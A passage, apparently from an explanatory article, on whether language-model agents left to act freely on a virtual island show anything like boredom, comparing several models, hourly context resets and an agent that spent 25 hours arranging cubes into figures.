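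The same file, which tells an agent that it gets bored easily, did not make other models equally active or lead them to explore widely. Cloos and colleagues gave it to five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These agents did far fewer things, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than acting on the island. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the difference in activity may come partly from the software.

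Artificial boredom is usually part of a reward. The island agents had no such reward, and some of their behaviour suggests that nothing else served the same purpose. The agent that believed it could not jump spent 25 hours in a row arranging cubes on the ground into figures, including a letter, an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of each hour, it checked a list of its earlier figures and chose a new one. This is close to novelty search with an archive, and the results resemble endless arrangements of silverware. An agent with artificial boredom would probably have moved on once it had nothing more to learn from arranging cubes.

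The hourly reset may also have interrupted repetition, as boredom would. It cleared the island and the context, and the agent began each hour with a summary of what it had already done. Cloos and colleagues introduced the resets because, without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Informal reports online also describe idle language models that end up repeating themselves, but these reports lack controls and do not count the models that did not. GPT-5's repeated making of the same potion is better evidence that a model can continue an activity after there is nothing left to learn from it. To test for boredom on the island, researchers could remove the resets, offer one activity the agent can still learn from and another it cannot, and record which one it leaves.

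None of these studies can show whether an agent feels bored, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether their agents experience anything. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, one agent wrote that it was "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and then answered each request to continue with a single full stop. A contented agent, a bored one or a program with no feelings might all do that. An agent's own words are poor evidence because language models learn from people's descriptions of boredom, and this agent also had a file describing it as easily bored.
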